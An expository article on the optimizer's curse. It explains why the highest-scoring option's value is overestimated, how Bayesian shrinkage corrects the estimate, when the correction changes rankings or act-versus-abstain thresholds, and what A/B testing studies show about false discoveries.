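# When overestimating the chosen option's value distorts an agent's decisions

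## What is the optimizer's curse, and how large is the overestimate?

Suppose an agent estimates the value of several plans and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The agent could be a company choosing an investment, a hospital choosing a treatment or a program choosing its next move. Every estimate contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value the agent overestimated. On average, the agent therefore gets less value than it estimated. Smith and Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

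The observation goes back at least to Brown (1974), whose *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* dealt with companies' revenue forecasts for capital projects. As Rasmusen (1992) sums it up in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, firms do not adopt projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the projects they do adopt look overoptimistic afterwards. Harrison and March (1984) wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a choice brings and what the decision-maker expected of it. The winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have misjudged the prize, has a similar mathematical structure. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the word "curse" does not refer to bad decisions. The agent may well have picked the right plan, but its estimate of that plan's value is wrong.

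### Why the average overestimate is never negative

An option's *true value* is the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 consulting study that produces an estimate, where calculating the true value might cost millions. Because the true value is an average, a plan with a true value of 10 may bring in 4 or 17 depending on luck, but this luck evens out over many decisions and does not contribute to the curse.

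The agent has only a *value estimate* for each option, which is the option's true value plus some random error. The estimate is *unbiased* if its errors for a given option average zero before any selection. The *overestimate* is the chosen option's value estimate minus its true value. Smith and Winkler call the average overestimate the "expected disappointment".

The proof fits on one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out for students. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option the agent chooses, the one with the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is really best. They may be the same option. Then

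$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b .$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $b$ has the highest true value, so subtracting $\mu_b$ leaves no more than subtracting $\mu_c$. The right-hand inequality holds because the agent chose $c$ for its high estimate, so $V_c$ is at least $V_b$. The true values alone determine which option is $b$, so $V_b$ is an unbiased estimate and $V_b - \mu_b$ averages zero over the noise. The average overestimate is therefore zero or more.

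This argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, the number of options, or whether the errors are independent. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove the stronger result in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that the average overestimate is strictly positive whenever the agent has any chance of picking the wrong option.

The middle term in the line above has a use of its own. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, split the overestimate into two parts:

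$$V_c - \mu_c \;=\; (V_c - \mu_b) \;+\; (\mu_b - \mu_c).$$

The part $\mu_b - \mu_c$ is the agent's *regret*, the true value it gave up by not picking the best option. The part $V_c - \mu_b$ is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best option's true value. An agent can overestimate even when it has no regret. If every option has the same true value, regret is zero whichever option the agent picks, but the winning estimate is still too high on average.

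### How large it gets

Smith and Winkler start with this case of equal true values. They take three options, each worth zero, and give each an independent estimate with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. More generally, for any three equally good options with noise of this kind, the expected overestimate is 85% of the noise's standard deviation.

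With two equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the noise. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give 1.74 for fifteen, and lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The overestimate therefore grows slowly as the agent considers more options. Going from two options to ten adds about one standard deviation, and going from ten to thirty adds only about half of one. An agent that scores ten equally good plans with noise of 20 points should expect the winning score to be about 31 points too high.

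Options are seldom equally good, and the overestimate shrinks as their true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler calculated the overestimate for three options with true values a fixed gap apart, again with noise of standard deviation 1. The figures they published in 2006 were too low, so the table gives a selection from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

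| Gap between true values | Expected overestimate, as printed in 2006 | Expected overestimate, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters to anyone who relied on the original paper for the size of the curse. With a gap of 1.0, the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time and still overestimates by an average of 0.54 times its noise, more than double the printed 0.22. With a gap of 2.0, it chooses correctly 92% of the time and overestimates by an average of 0.21 times its noise, about four times the printed figure.

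Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model but do not describe the error. At a gap of 2.0, the agent chooses wrongly 8% of the time, nearly always by taking the middle option, which is worth 2.0 less than the best, so its average regret is about 0.16. Subtracting 0.16 from the corrected 0.21 leaves 0.05, the figure printed in 2006. The original simulation probably subtracted the best option's true value, rather than the chosen option's, from the winning estimate, and so left out the regret in Berman and colleagues' identity.

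These figures all assume independent errors, but real estimates often share errors. Smith and Winkler mention rival strategies for one research project, whose estimates may all depend on the same guess at the chance of technical success, and rival ways to develop an oil field, whose estimates all depend on the same guess at how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, every option looks too good by a similar amount, so the shared error gives no option an advantage when the agent picks the highest estimate.

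In their example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount $d$. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is high, in which case the agent picks a high one and overestimates by $d$. In the other 25% of cases, both are low and it underestimates by $d$, so the average overestimate is $d/2$. If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always disagree, one estimate is always high and the agent always overestimates by $d$. For normally distributed errors in which every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the average overestimate is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.75 cuts the 0.85 for three equally good options to about 0.42.

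Measuring the curse in real decisions is harder because estimates may already be biased before anyone selects among them. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate the two causes in 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department put out to bid between 2000 and 2014. The department normally takes the lowest bid, so the curse tends to make it underestimate cost rather than overestimate value. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of 11%. Under their model, only about 24% of that overrun came from a general tendency to bid too low, and the rest came from selection.

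The split rests on modelling assumptions, since nobody learns what the losing bidders would have ended up charging. But the usual shortcut, a standard regression on the chosen options alone, is worse. In a simulation where systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, the regression attributed all of it to bias. An organisation that reviews only the projects it went ahead with will tend to conclude that its forecasters are optimists, even when much of the shortfall comes from how it chooses projects.

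### Shrinkage, and why it removes the disappointment

Smith and Winkler propose that the agent stop taking estimates at face value. Suppose the agent knows from experience that the true values of plans like these average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. This distribution, which the agent holds before seeing any estimates, is its *prior*. Now a plan scores 80, and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 20. Plans 30 points above average are rare here, while errors of 30 points are fairly common, so most of the excess is probably error.

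If both the prior and the noise are normal, the expected true value given the estimate is

$$\text{posterior mean} = m + a\,(V - m), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{prior variance}}},$$

where $m$ is the prior mean and $V$ the estimate. Moving the estimate toward the prior mean in this way is called *shrinkage*. In the example the noise variance is 400 and the prior variance 100, so $a$ is 1/5 and the posterior mean is 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56. With careful scoring, at a noise standard deviation of 5, $a$ would be 0.8 and the same score of 80 would shrink only to 74. Low values of $a$ do turn up in practice. *SAGE* (2026) applies the formula to the measured gains of prompts that an AI system promoted for scoring best. The noise in those measurements had a larger standard deviation than the true gains, which puts $a$ below one half.

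The formula has no term for how many plans the agent compared, or for the fact that this plan won. It doesn't need one, even though the overestimate grows with the number of options, because comparing more plans raises the top estimate and the formula shrinks a higher estimate by more points. Suppose the agent compares ten plans from the example. Their estimates have a standard deviation of about 22 points, prior and noise together, so the highest of the ten averages about 84. The winning plan's posterior mean and true value both average about 57. An agent that believed the estimate would be disappointed by about 27 points on average, whereas believing the posterior mean would lead to no average disappointment.

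The general argument does not require normal distributions, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through it step by step. An agent could see exactly the same complete set of estimates in many situations with different true values. Because it chooses based on the estimates, it picks the same option, $k$, in all of them. The posterior mean of $k$ is by definition the average of its true value over all the situations with those estimates, so on average the agent gets what it expected. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so it holds overall.

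Unbiased estimates lack this protection because their errors average zero over the noise for a fixed true value. When the agent chooses, it knows the estimates but not the true values.

The statistician Philip Dawid made the same point in 1994 about Bayesian inference in general. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or because it looked extreme. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked this in a simulation with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, which makes $a$ equal to 0.2. Senn drew one of ten options at random in 500 runs and took the option with the highest estimate in another 500. The slope of true value against estimate was 0.19 for the random draws and 0.20 for the highest-estimate options. Selection raised the estimates but did not change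 the true value to expect from a given estimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports the same pattern in 10,000 simulated experiments that had to pass a threshold. The unadjusted estimates of the experiments that passed were too high, but the errors of the shrunk estimates averaged zero whatever the threshold.

Many statisticians find this hard to accept, and Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why their intuition is wrong. An agent with a fully specified prior is claiming to know as much as if it had measured thousands of similar options with enormous samples. The other nine estimates in today's batch are little evidence by comparison. They matter more if the agent is less sure of its prior and suspects that this batch as a whole may be better or worse than usual. In one of Senn's examples, the top estimate is 3 and the others average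 1. If the options are independent draws from a known prior, the posterior mean of the top one is 2, however many others there are. If instead all the options in a batch of five share a single unknown true value, the same formulas give about 1.3.

The guarantee depends on the prior being accurate. If the agent choosing among the ten plans believes that true values have a standard deviation of 40 points, when it is actually 10, it computes $a$ as 0.8 and shrinks the average winning score only from 84 to 78. The winner's true value still averages 57, so 21 points of overestimate remain. A very wide prior is a strong claim that the options differ enormously, though it can feel like a modest admission of ignorance. If the claim were true, noise would seldom decide the winner and there would be little to correct. Dawid, replying to Senn's 2013 article, warned that selecting a quantity after seeing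 the data can "enormously" increase the sensitivity of a Bayesian answer to the choice of prior.

Ben-Haim objects that the method doesn't specify where the distributions come from. Smith and Winkler partly address this problem by treating the prior mean as uncertain too. Each estimate then shrinks toward a weighted average of the agent's initial guess and the mean of the current estimates, so a poor guess about the typical option does less damage. The agent still has to get the spread of true values from another source, such as a record of how earlier options turned out.

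## When does the overestimate leave the choice unchanged?

In the shrinkage example, the ten plans' true values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 20. If the three highest scores are 84, 72 and 65, shrinkage lowers them to 56.8, 54.4 and 53. The agent now expects far less from the top plan but still ranks it first, so it carries out the same plan it would have chosen without the correction.

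### Why the order survives

All ten plans have the same prior mean $m$ and the same shrinkage factor $a$. The difference between the posterior means of any two of them is therefore

$$[m + a(V_i - m)] - [m + a(V_j - m)] = a\,(V_i - V_j).$$

Because $a$ is positive, the option with the higher estimate also has the higher posterior mean, however much the estimates shrink. The top plan's lead falls from 12 points to 2.4, but it remains the top plan. The ranking also stays the same if the agent comes to suspect that today's plans are all worse than usual, because lowering $m$ reduces every posterior mean by the same number of points.

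The true values need not follow a normal distribution. Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, study how to rank schools, hospitals and the like from noisy measurements. They use a result known as Tweedie's formula, which works for any prior as long as the noise is normal. For noise with variance $\sigma^2$ it reads

$$\text{posterior mean} = V + \sigma^2\,\frac{f'(V)}{f(V)},$$

where $f$ is the density of the estimates, the curve that a histogram of a great many of them would approach. Where the curve slopes downward, as it does among unusually high estimates, the formula lowers the estimate. The size of the correction can vary irregularly from one estimate to the next. But the slope of the posterior mean as $V$ rises equals the variance of the true value given the estimate, divided by $\sigma^2$, and a variance is never negative. A higher estimate therefore never leads to a lower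 posterior mean.

Normal noise matters more here than a normal prior. For example, a scoring program's noise might usually have a standard deviation of 5, but a standard deviation of 100 on the 5% of plans where the program malfunctions. With the same prior as before, a score of 80 has a posterior mean of about 70. A score of 150 almost certainly comes from a malfunction, so its posterior mean is only about 51. The plan with the higher score should therefore rank lower, even though both plans had the same prior and the same chance of a malfunction before scoring.

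A second argument for taking the highest estimate doesn't require a prior. Gu and Koenker recount that in 1950 the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur considered all "impartial" rules, meaning those that depend only on the options' estimates and not on their labels, including rules that spread the choice over several options. He proved that if the noise is normal with the same variance for each option, no impartial rule has lower average regret than picking the highest estimate, whatever the true values are.

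An agent can lose value by dividing its choice among options whose estimates don't differ significantly instead of picking the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two plans differ by 10 points in true value and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 20. A significance test would probably miss the difference. Splitting evenly between the plans loses 5 points compared with choosing the better one. Picking the plan with the higher estimate selects the worse plan 36% of the time, for an average loss of 3.6 points.

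### What has to hold

Correcting the estimates is guaranteed to preserve the options' order only if the same formula applies to every estimate, so the options need equally precise estimates and a common prior. If precision differs, a plan with a precise score of 70 can deserve to rank above one with a noisy score of 80. Different priors can also reverse the order, even when the scores are equally precise. Suppose experimental plans average 30 points and ordinary plans average 50, with the same spread. An experimental plan that scores 90 then has a posterior mean of 42, below the 56.8 of the ordinary plan that scored 84.

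Gu and Koenker prove that when estimates are equally precise, ranking options by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of belonging in, say, the top tenth. The agent therefore also doesn't have to choose between these two criteria. With unequal precision, the two rankings can differ.

The remaining conditions concern how the agent uses its estimates. It must be picking one option, or a fixed number of equally sized ones, because shrinkage leaves the same options in the top three. It must also use only the order of the estimates. If it needs to know how much better the leading plan is, shrinkage matters, because it reduces the estimated lead from 12 points to 2.4.

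### Regret and overestimation are different problems

A choice can be bad even when the overestimate doesn't change it. Regret and overestimation both come from noisy estimates, so people often confuse them, but either can change without the other.

The "selective" winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the chosen option's true value, and the "global" winner's curse is the winning estimate minus the best option's true value. Rearranging the identity from Berman and colleagues shows that regret equals the selective curse minus the global curse.

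Suppose plan A is really worth 60 and plan B 54, but the agent estimates A at 63 and B at 67. It picks B, so its regret is 6, the difference between the plans' true values. Its estimate of B is 13 points too high. Shrinkage lowers that estimate to 53.4, which is within 0.6 of B's true value, but the agent still picks B and its regret is still 6.

Correcting the chosen option's estimate without changing the choice does not change the difference between the best option's true value and the chosen option's true value. If the agent ever picks wrongly, a single estimate cannot be an unbiased forecast of both values. An estimate that is right on average about the chosen option will, on average, fall short of the best option's true value by exactly the average regret.

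Berman and colleagues calculate the average regret for two options with normal noise by multiplying the gap in true value by the probability of picking the worse option. The table shows this regret for two plans scored with a noise standard deviation of 20 points, along with the two overestimates from the same model.

| Gap in true value | Chance of picking the worse plan | Average regret | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Average excess over the best plan's true value |
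|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equally good) | 0.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 36% | 3.6 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 24% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 14% | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good, and in that case the agent loses nothing by choosing either one. Regret is highest when the gap between the plans' true values is about as large as the noise in the estimates. If the gap is smaller, choosing the worse plan loses little value, and if it is larger, the agent rarely makes that mistake. A large overestimate therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much value the agent is losing through its choices.

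Rearranging the estimates can't remove the regret that remains; the agent would need better measurements. Gu and Koenker show that when an agent tries to select the top tenth of a large group, and the noise varies as much as the true values do, slightly more than half of the selected options don't belong in the top tenth, even if the selection rule uses the exact prior and noise level. When the true values have five times the variance of the noise, the share is still about 30%.

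### Choosing well and forecasting well call for different methods

Berman and colleagues compared about ten ways of handling the winner's estimate. They simulated experiments in which 20 to 100 people each received one of two treatments, and ran each setting 20,000 times. They measured the difference between the treatments with Cohen's d, the gap between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

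Two of the corrections come up repeatedly in their results. *Cross-fitting* splits the data in half, picks a winner on one half and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The *bootstrap* resamples the real data to create many artificial datasets and picks a winner in each. It then measures how inflated those winners' estimates are and subtracts that amount from the real winner's estimate.

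| Effect size (d) | Least bias about the chosen treatment | Least bias about the best treatment | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected estimate |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected estimate |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected estimate | Uncorrected estimate | Uncorrected estimate |

Unless the treatments are equally good, the uncorrected estimate is better for choosing between them. When they differ by d = 0.8, it is also better for predicting how well the chosen treatment will work, because the better treatment is usually chosen and there is little bias to correct.

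The bootstrap corrections have the same regret as the uncorrected estimate because they adjust the chosen option's estimated value only after the agent has used all the data to choose it. Splitting the data increases regret because the agent chooses using only half the observations, which doubles the variance of the estimates. For the two plans with a gap of 20 points, this would raise the average regret from 4.8 to 6.2.

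Shrinkage can also worsen a choice by creating a tie, a case that the order-preservation argument doesn't cover. The version that Berman and colleagues tested estimates the prior variance from the data. If the two averages differ by less than noise alone would typically produce, that estimate is zero and both treatments get the same corrected value. An agent that chooses from the corrected values then has to break the tie arbitrarily, although the raw estimates still contained a little information about which treatment was better.

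The obvious solution is to use all the data to choose and a separate method to forecast. Cross-fitting is one such method, but it tends to forecast too low because it estimates the value of choices made on half the data, which are slightly worse than the agent's actual choice. In the 20-point example, its forecast would be about 1.4 points too low on average, compared with 8.8 points too high for the uncorrected estimate.

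The simulations used few people and only two treatments, but the pattern held in a more realistic test. Berman and colleagues matched a simulation to data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for online experiments. This simulation divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten variations, and each variation had an 82% chance of having no effect. The uncorrected estimate had the lowest regret for every number of variations. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few variations, and shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew.

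### Correcting only the winner

Discounting only the top estimate, on the grounds that it is the inflated one, can do more harm than ignoring the curse. In the batch of ten plans, the winning score averages 84 and overestimates its plan by about 27. An agent that subtracts 27 from the top score gets 57, which is below the runner-up's 72, so it switches to the runner-up.

The figure of 57 is a good forecast, but comparing it with 72 is a mistake because 72 is a raw score. The runner-up's posterior mean is about 54, so the agent loses between two and three points on average by switching. Senn's simulation showed that a winning score is no less trustworthy than a losing score of the same size. Smith and Winkler's method, as Ben-Haim describes it, is to calculate the posterior mean of every option before picking the highest.

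The agent could also avoid the mistake by not stopping after one correction. If it went on to correct the runner-up, then the next leader, and so on, it would eventually return to the original winner, whose corrected score of 57 would be higher than every other corrected score and every remaining raw score.

An organisation can make this mistake without using a formula. Suppose it re-scores its leading plan to be safe but leaves the others alone. The new score averages 57, so the plan now seems worse than a rival whose score of 72 nobody has rechecked. Re-scoring the leader was reasonable, but its new score is comparable only with new scores or properly shrunk estimates for the rivals.

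### Is the curse an objection to choosing by expected value?

If the evidence about each option is equally strong, correcting for the optimizer's curse doesn't change the options' order. A donor who ranks charities by the good they are expected to do should expect less from the top charity after the correction, but it is still the top charity. So the curse isn't a reason to stop choosing by estimated expected value in this case, although people sometimes cite it as one. It is a reason to criticize someone who announces, without correcting for selection, that the top charity will prevent 900 illnesses, but not someone who used the estimates only to decide where to give.

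The argument that the overestimate leaves the choice unchanged applies only when the estimates are roughly equally precise. The usual reply, which is correct, is that they seldom are. One charity may have several large trials behind it and another only a rough calculation. The curse then inflates the weakly supported estimates most, and a proper Bayesian treatment systematically moves the choice toward options with stronger evidence, meaning evidence that would justify moving further from the prior.

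But the original objection still fails, because a posterior mean is itself an expected value. A donor who corrects for weak evidence and then picks the highest posterior mean is still choosing by expected value. The valid complaint is about taking raw estimates literally when some are much noisier than others. Gelman likewise remarks in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer isn't necessarily deciding badly.

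The overestimate can do harm if the agent compares the winner's estimate with a number that isn't inflated in the same way, or if the size of the estimate matters. Two estimates are inflated in the same way if one formula corrects both, even if they are too high by different amounts. The top two scores in the batch of ten are too high by about 27 and 18 points, but the same formula corrects both, so the plan that scored 84 rightly beats the plan that scored 72. It would wrongly beat an alternative worth exactly 60, because its posterior mean is only 56.8. And if the agent has already committed to spending 84 points' worth of benefits, it will fall about 27 points short, even though none of the other nine plans was a better choice.

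## When does the overestimate make an agent act when it should abstain?

Sometimes an agent must choose between carrying out its best candidate and doing nothing, and it knows what doing nothing is worth. A company can leave its website as it is, for example, and an investor can keep cash in the bank. The value of doing nothing is the *bar* that a candidate must exceed. Selection inflates the best candidate's estimate but not the bar, so an agent that compares the two directly may act when it should abstain. If the bar were exactly 60 in the batch of ten, a plan would need a score above 100 to justify acting, and the leader scored only 84.

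### Where the threshold lies

The agent should act if the best candidate's posterior mean exceeds the bar. Write $B$ for the bar, $m$ for the prior mean, $s^2$ for the prior variance and $e^2$ for the noise variance. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the agent should act when

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(V-m) \;>\; B.$$

Solving for the estimate $V$ gives

$$V \;>\; B + \frac{e^2}{s^2}\,(B-m), \qquad\text{or, with a bar of zero,}\qquad V \;>\; -\,m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

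Rasmusen derived the general version for a firm that compares new policies with one whose profit it already knows. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the version with a threshold of zero for AI systems that modify themselves and keep the changes that score well.

An agent should act only if an option's estimated value exceeds the value of abstaining by a large enough margin. That margin is the gap between the value of abstaining and the prior mean, multiplied by the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. In one of Rasmusen's examples, the current policy is worth 100 and new policies average 90, with a standard deviation of 15. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 15, the firm should adopt a new policy only if its estimated value is at least 110. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40, the threshold rises to 171.

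A cost of acting raises the estimate needed to justify acting by more than the cost itself. Suppose the current policy is worth 100, new policies also average 100, and switching costs 5. A new policy estimated at 106 seems to offer a gain of 1 after the cost. But if the noise variance equals the prior variance, the new policy's posterior mean is 103, so switching would lose 2 on average. The agent should switch only if the estimate is above 110, rather than 105.

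If the noise is normal, the best rule is still a single threshold even when the prior isn't normal. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A/B Testing* for a company that can adopt any number of new features. Only the formula for the threshold changes.

### Acting too often and acting too rarely

A naive agent takes estimates at face value, so with a bar of zero it acts on any positive estimate. If the prior mean is also zero, the right threshold is zero, and the agent already chooses correctly even though it will be disappointed by what it gets. Shrinkage might cut an estimate of 3 to 0.3, but it can't make it negative.

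If candidates are harmful on average, the threshold is positive and the naive agent acts too often. This is common, because most changes to something that already works well make it worse or do nothing.

If candidates are beneficial on average, the threshold is negative and the naive agent acts too rarely. Suppose the prior mean is 1 and both variances are 1, so the threshold is −1. A candidate estimated at −0.5 has a posterior mean of 0.25, and the agent should act on it. A naive agent with a single candidate would wrongly abstain 16% of the time. With ten candidates it would almost never do so, because at least one estimate would nearly always be positive. However, Rasmusen notes that an agent free to adopt an untested candidate should prefer it to a tested one whose estimate is below the prior mean. Here the untested candidate has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.25 for the tested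 one.

If the agent knows the prior and the errors are independent, neither the posterior mean nor the threshold depends on the number of candidates, so the threshold is the same for the best of ten as for a lone candidate. Standard statistical practice, by contrast, requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can make one of ten possible changes to a product, or none. The changes' true values are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about one in six is beneficial. The noise in the agent's estimates also has a standard deviation of 1. The agent should therefore make a change only if its estimated value is above 1. A change with an estimate between 0 and 1 looks like an improvement but has a negative posterior mean.

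The estimates have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The probability that all ten fall below 0 is $\Phi(0.707)^{10}$, or 6.5%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all ten fall below 1 is $\Phi(1.414)^{10}$, or 44.1%. The highest estimate therefore lies between 0 and 1 in 37.6% of batches, and in those batches the naive agent acts when it should abstain.

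The table compares the naive threshold, the right one, and 1.96 (the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance). The gain is the average true value per batch, counting abstentions as zero.

| Threshold | Batches in which the agent acts | Share of actions that do harm | Average overestimate when it acts | Average gain per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 44% | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 56% | 31% | 1.4 | 0.21 |
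| 1.96 | 17% | 16% | 1.7 | 0.13 |

The naive agent loses nearly 40% of the gain it could have had because it acts too often. Even at the right threshold, 31% of actions do harm, because the estimates are noisy. Raising the threshold to 1.96 halves that share, but the agent then misses so many good changes that it gains no more than the naive agent.

As the number of candidates grows, the naive agent's mistake becomes more common and then less common. It wrongly acts 16% of the time with one candidate, 42% with six, and 9% with thirty. The rate falls because the best of thirty estimates usually exceeds 1, which is high enough to justify acting. But if every candidate's true value is exactly −1, each additional candidate makes a harmful action more likely. A single estimate is then positive 16% of the time, while at least one of ten is positive 82% of the time.

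Errors that the candidates share also matter more when the agent is deciding whether to act than when it is only ranking them. If all ten estimates rely on the same overoptimistic sales forecast, their order doesn't change, but the forecast can push many of them above the bar at once. The agent can partly detect this from the average of the ten estimates. Suppose a shared error accounts for half the noise variance in the example. Hu and Tang's formula then gives a top estimate of 1.2 a posterior mean of 0.47 if the ten estimates average −1, as the prior predicts. If they average 0.2, the posterior mean falls to −0.15, and the agent should abstain.

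### The satisficer's curse

An agent can overestimate the option it adopts even when it considers only one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a threshold. To "satisfice" is to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

Suppose a change has a true value of −1 and the noise in the agent's estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is right on average, but the naive agent makes the change only when the error is greater than 1. Hu and Tang calculate that the average error in those cases is 1.53. When the agent acts, it therefore expects an average gain of about 0.53 from a change that lowers value by 1.

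Marks considers this curse more general than the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse. An agent that picks the highest of ten estimates accepts an option because its estimate exceeds the best of the other nine. The optimizer's curse is therefore a special case in which the other options set the threshold.

An agent can be disappointed in this way even when its threshold is high enough. In the worked example, the agent with the right threshold overestimates its chosen change by 1.4 on average, compared with 1.1 for the naive agent, because it acts only on higher estimates. Rasmusen similarly points out that a firm's project can fall short of its estimate and still be better than the alternative. If the firm raised its threshold in response to disappointing projects, the next ones would fall even further short of their raw estimates. Shrinking the forecasts would solve that problem without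 changing which projects the firm adopts, provided the threshold was already right.

### Evidence from A/B tests

Online companies make many such decisions using *A/B tests*, which show visitors different versions of a product at random and compare the results. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Of the results statistically significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false discoveries, meaning that the change had no effect. At the 10% level, the share was 28% to 37%.

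These shares are much higher than 5% because the significance level limits only the fraction of useless changes that pass the test, and useless changes can make up a larger fraction of everything that passes. Suppose 700 of 1,000 changes have no effect. About 35 of these will produce a significant result by luck. If 140 of the 300 changes that do have an effect also produce significant results, then 35 of the 175 significant results, or one in five, are false discoveries.

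The false discovery rate therefore depends on how often a company's ideas work, just as the right threshold depends on the prior mean. Kohavi (2022) lists success rates for several companies alongside the risk that a significant improvement isn't real. At Microsoft, 33% of tested ideas succeed and the risk is 5.9%. At Bing, its search engine, both figures are 15%. At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, 10% of ideas succeed and the risk is 22%. These risks all match a calculation in which a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of passing and a good one an 80% chance, so the differences come entirely from the success rates.

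An experimenter with only one candidate can also create a selection effect by choosing when to stop the test. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40% among the affected experiments. They estimate that if a false discovery makes a company stop looking for better ideas, the company loses 1.95% in lift (the improvement in the outcome the test measures), which is larger than about three quarters of the lifts they observed.

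A false discovery is not always a mistaken action. Adopting a useless change does no harm if the change is free and the company keeps looking for better ones, so a false discovery rate of 20% does not by itself show that the company's threshold is too low.

### When a few candidates are far better than the rest

With a normal prior and equally precise estimates, the formula moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior mean. This works badly if the distribution of true effects is *fat-tailed*, meaning that most ideas do almost nothing and a few are huge successes. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of experimentation for this case and applies it to Bing. The 2018 version used about 1,505 Bing experiments and estimated tails so fat that the variance of the true effects would be infinite.

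When effects have tails this fat, a modest positive estimate is probably luck, because typical effects are tiny compared with the noise. A very large estimate is more likely to come from a rare success than from an equally large error, so it needs little shrinkage. The opposite was true of the scoring program that sometimes malfunctioned, because its noise had the fat tails.

*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) calculates the right thresholds for a prior close to its Bing estimates. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. The last column applies the normal formula to a prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data.

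| Cost of adopting a change, as an equivalent loss of quality | Threshold with fat tails | Threshold with a normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 5.69 |

An estimated improvement of 0.054% shrinks to 0.010%, while one of 0.081% shrinks only to 0.050%. If adoption costs 0.01%, a company that wrongly assumed a normal prior would adopt too many small, lucky results. If adoption costs 0.05%, it would reject some of its most valuable discoveries.

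It can be hard to know which case applies. In their 2018 version, Azevedo and colleagues warn that faults in running the experiments can produce a few extreme results, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of fat-tailed true effects. The company would then place the most trust in its largest estimates, even though they would be the least reliable. The team restricted its analysis to similar kinds of experiments at Bing to reduce such problems, and cautions against applying the result to newer products or to fields such as poverty relief.

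### What a threshold that is too high costs

Excessive caution is harder to notice, because an agent usually finds out when it has adopted a bad candidate but, as Rasmusen points out, may never learn what it missed by rejecting a good one. Counting successes doesn't solve this, because it favours the naive agent. In the worked example, the naive agent makes a beneficial change in 53% of batches, compared with 38% for the agent with the right threshold, which does better overall only because it avoids enough harmful changes.

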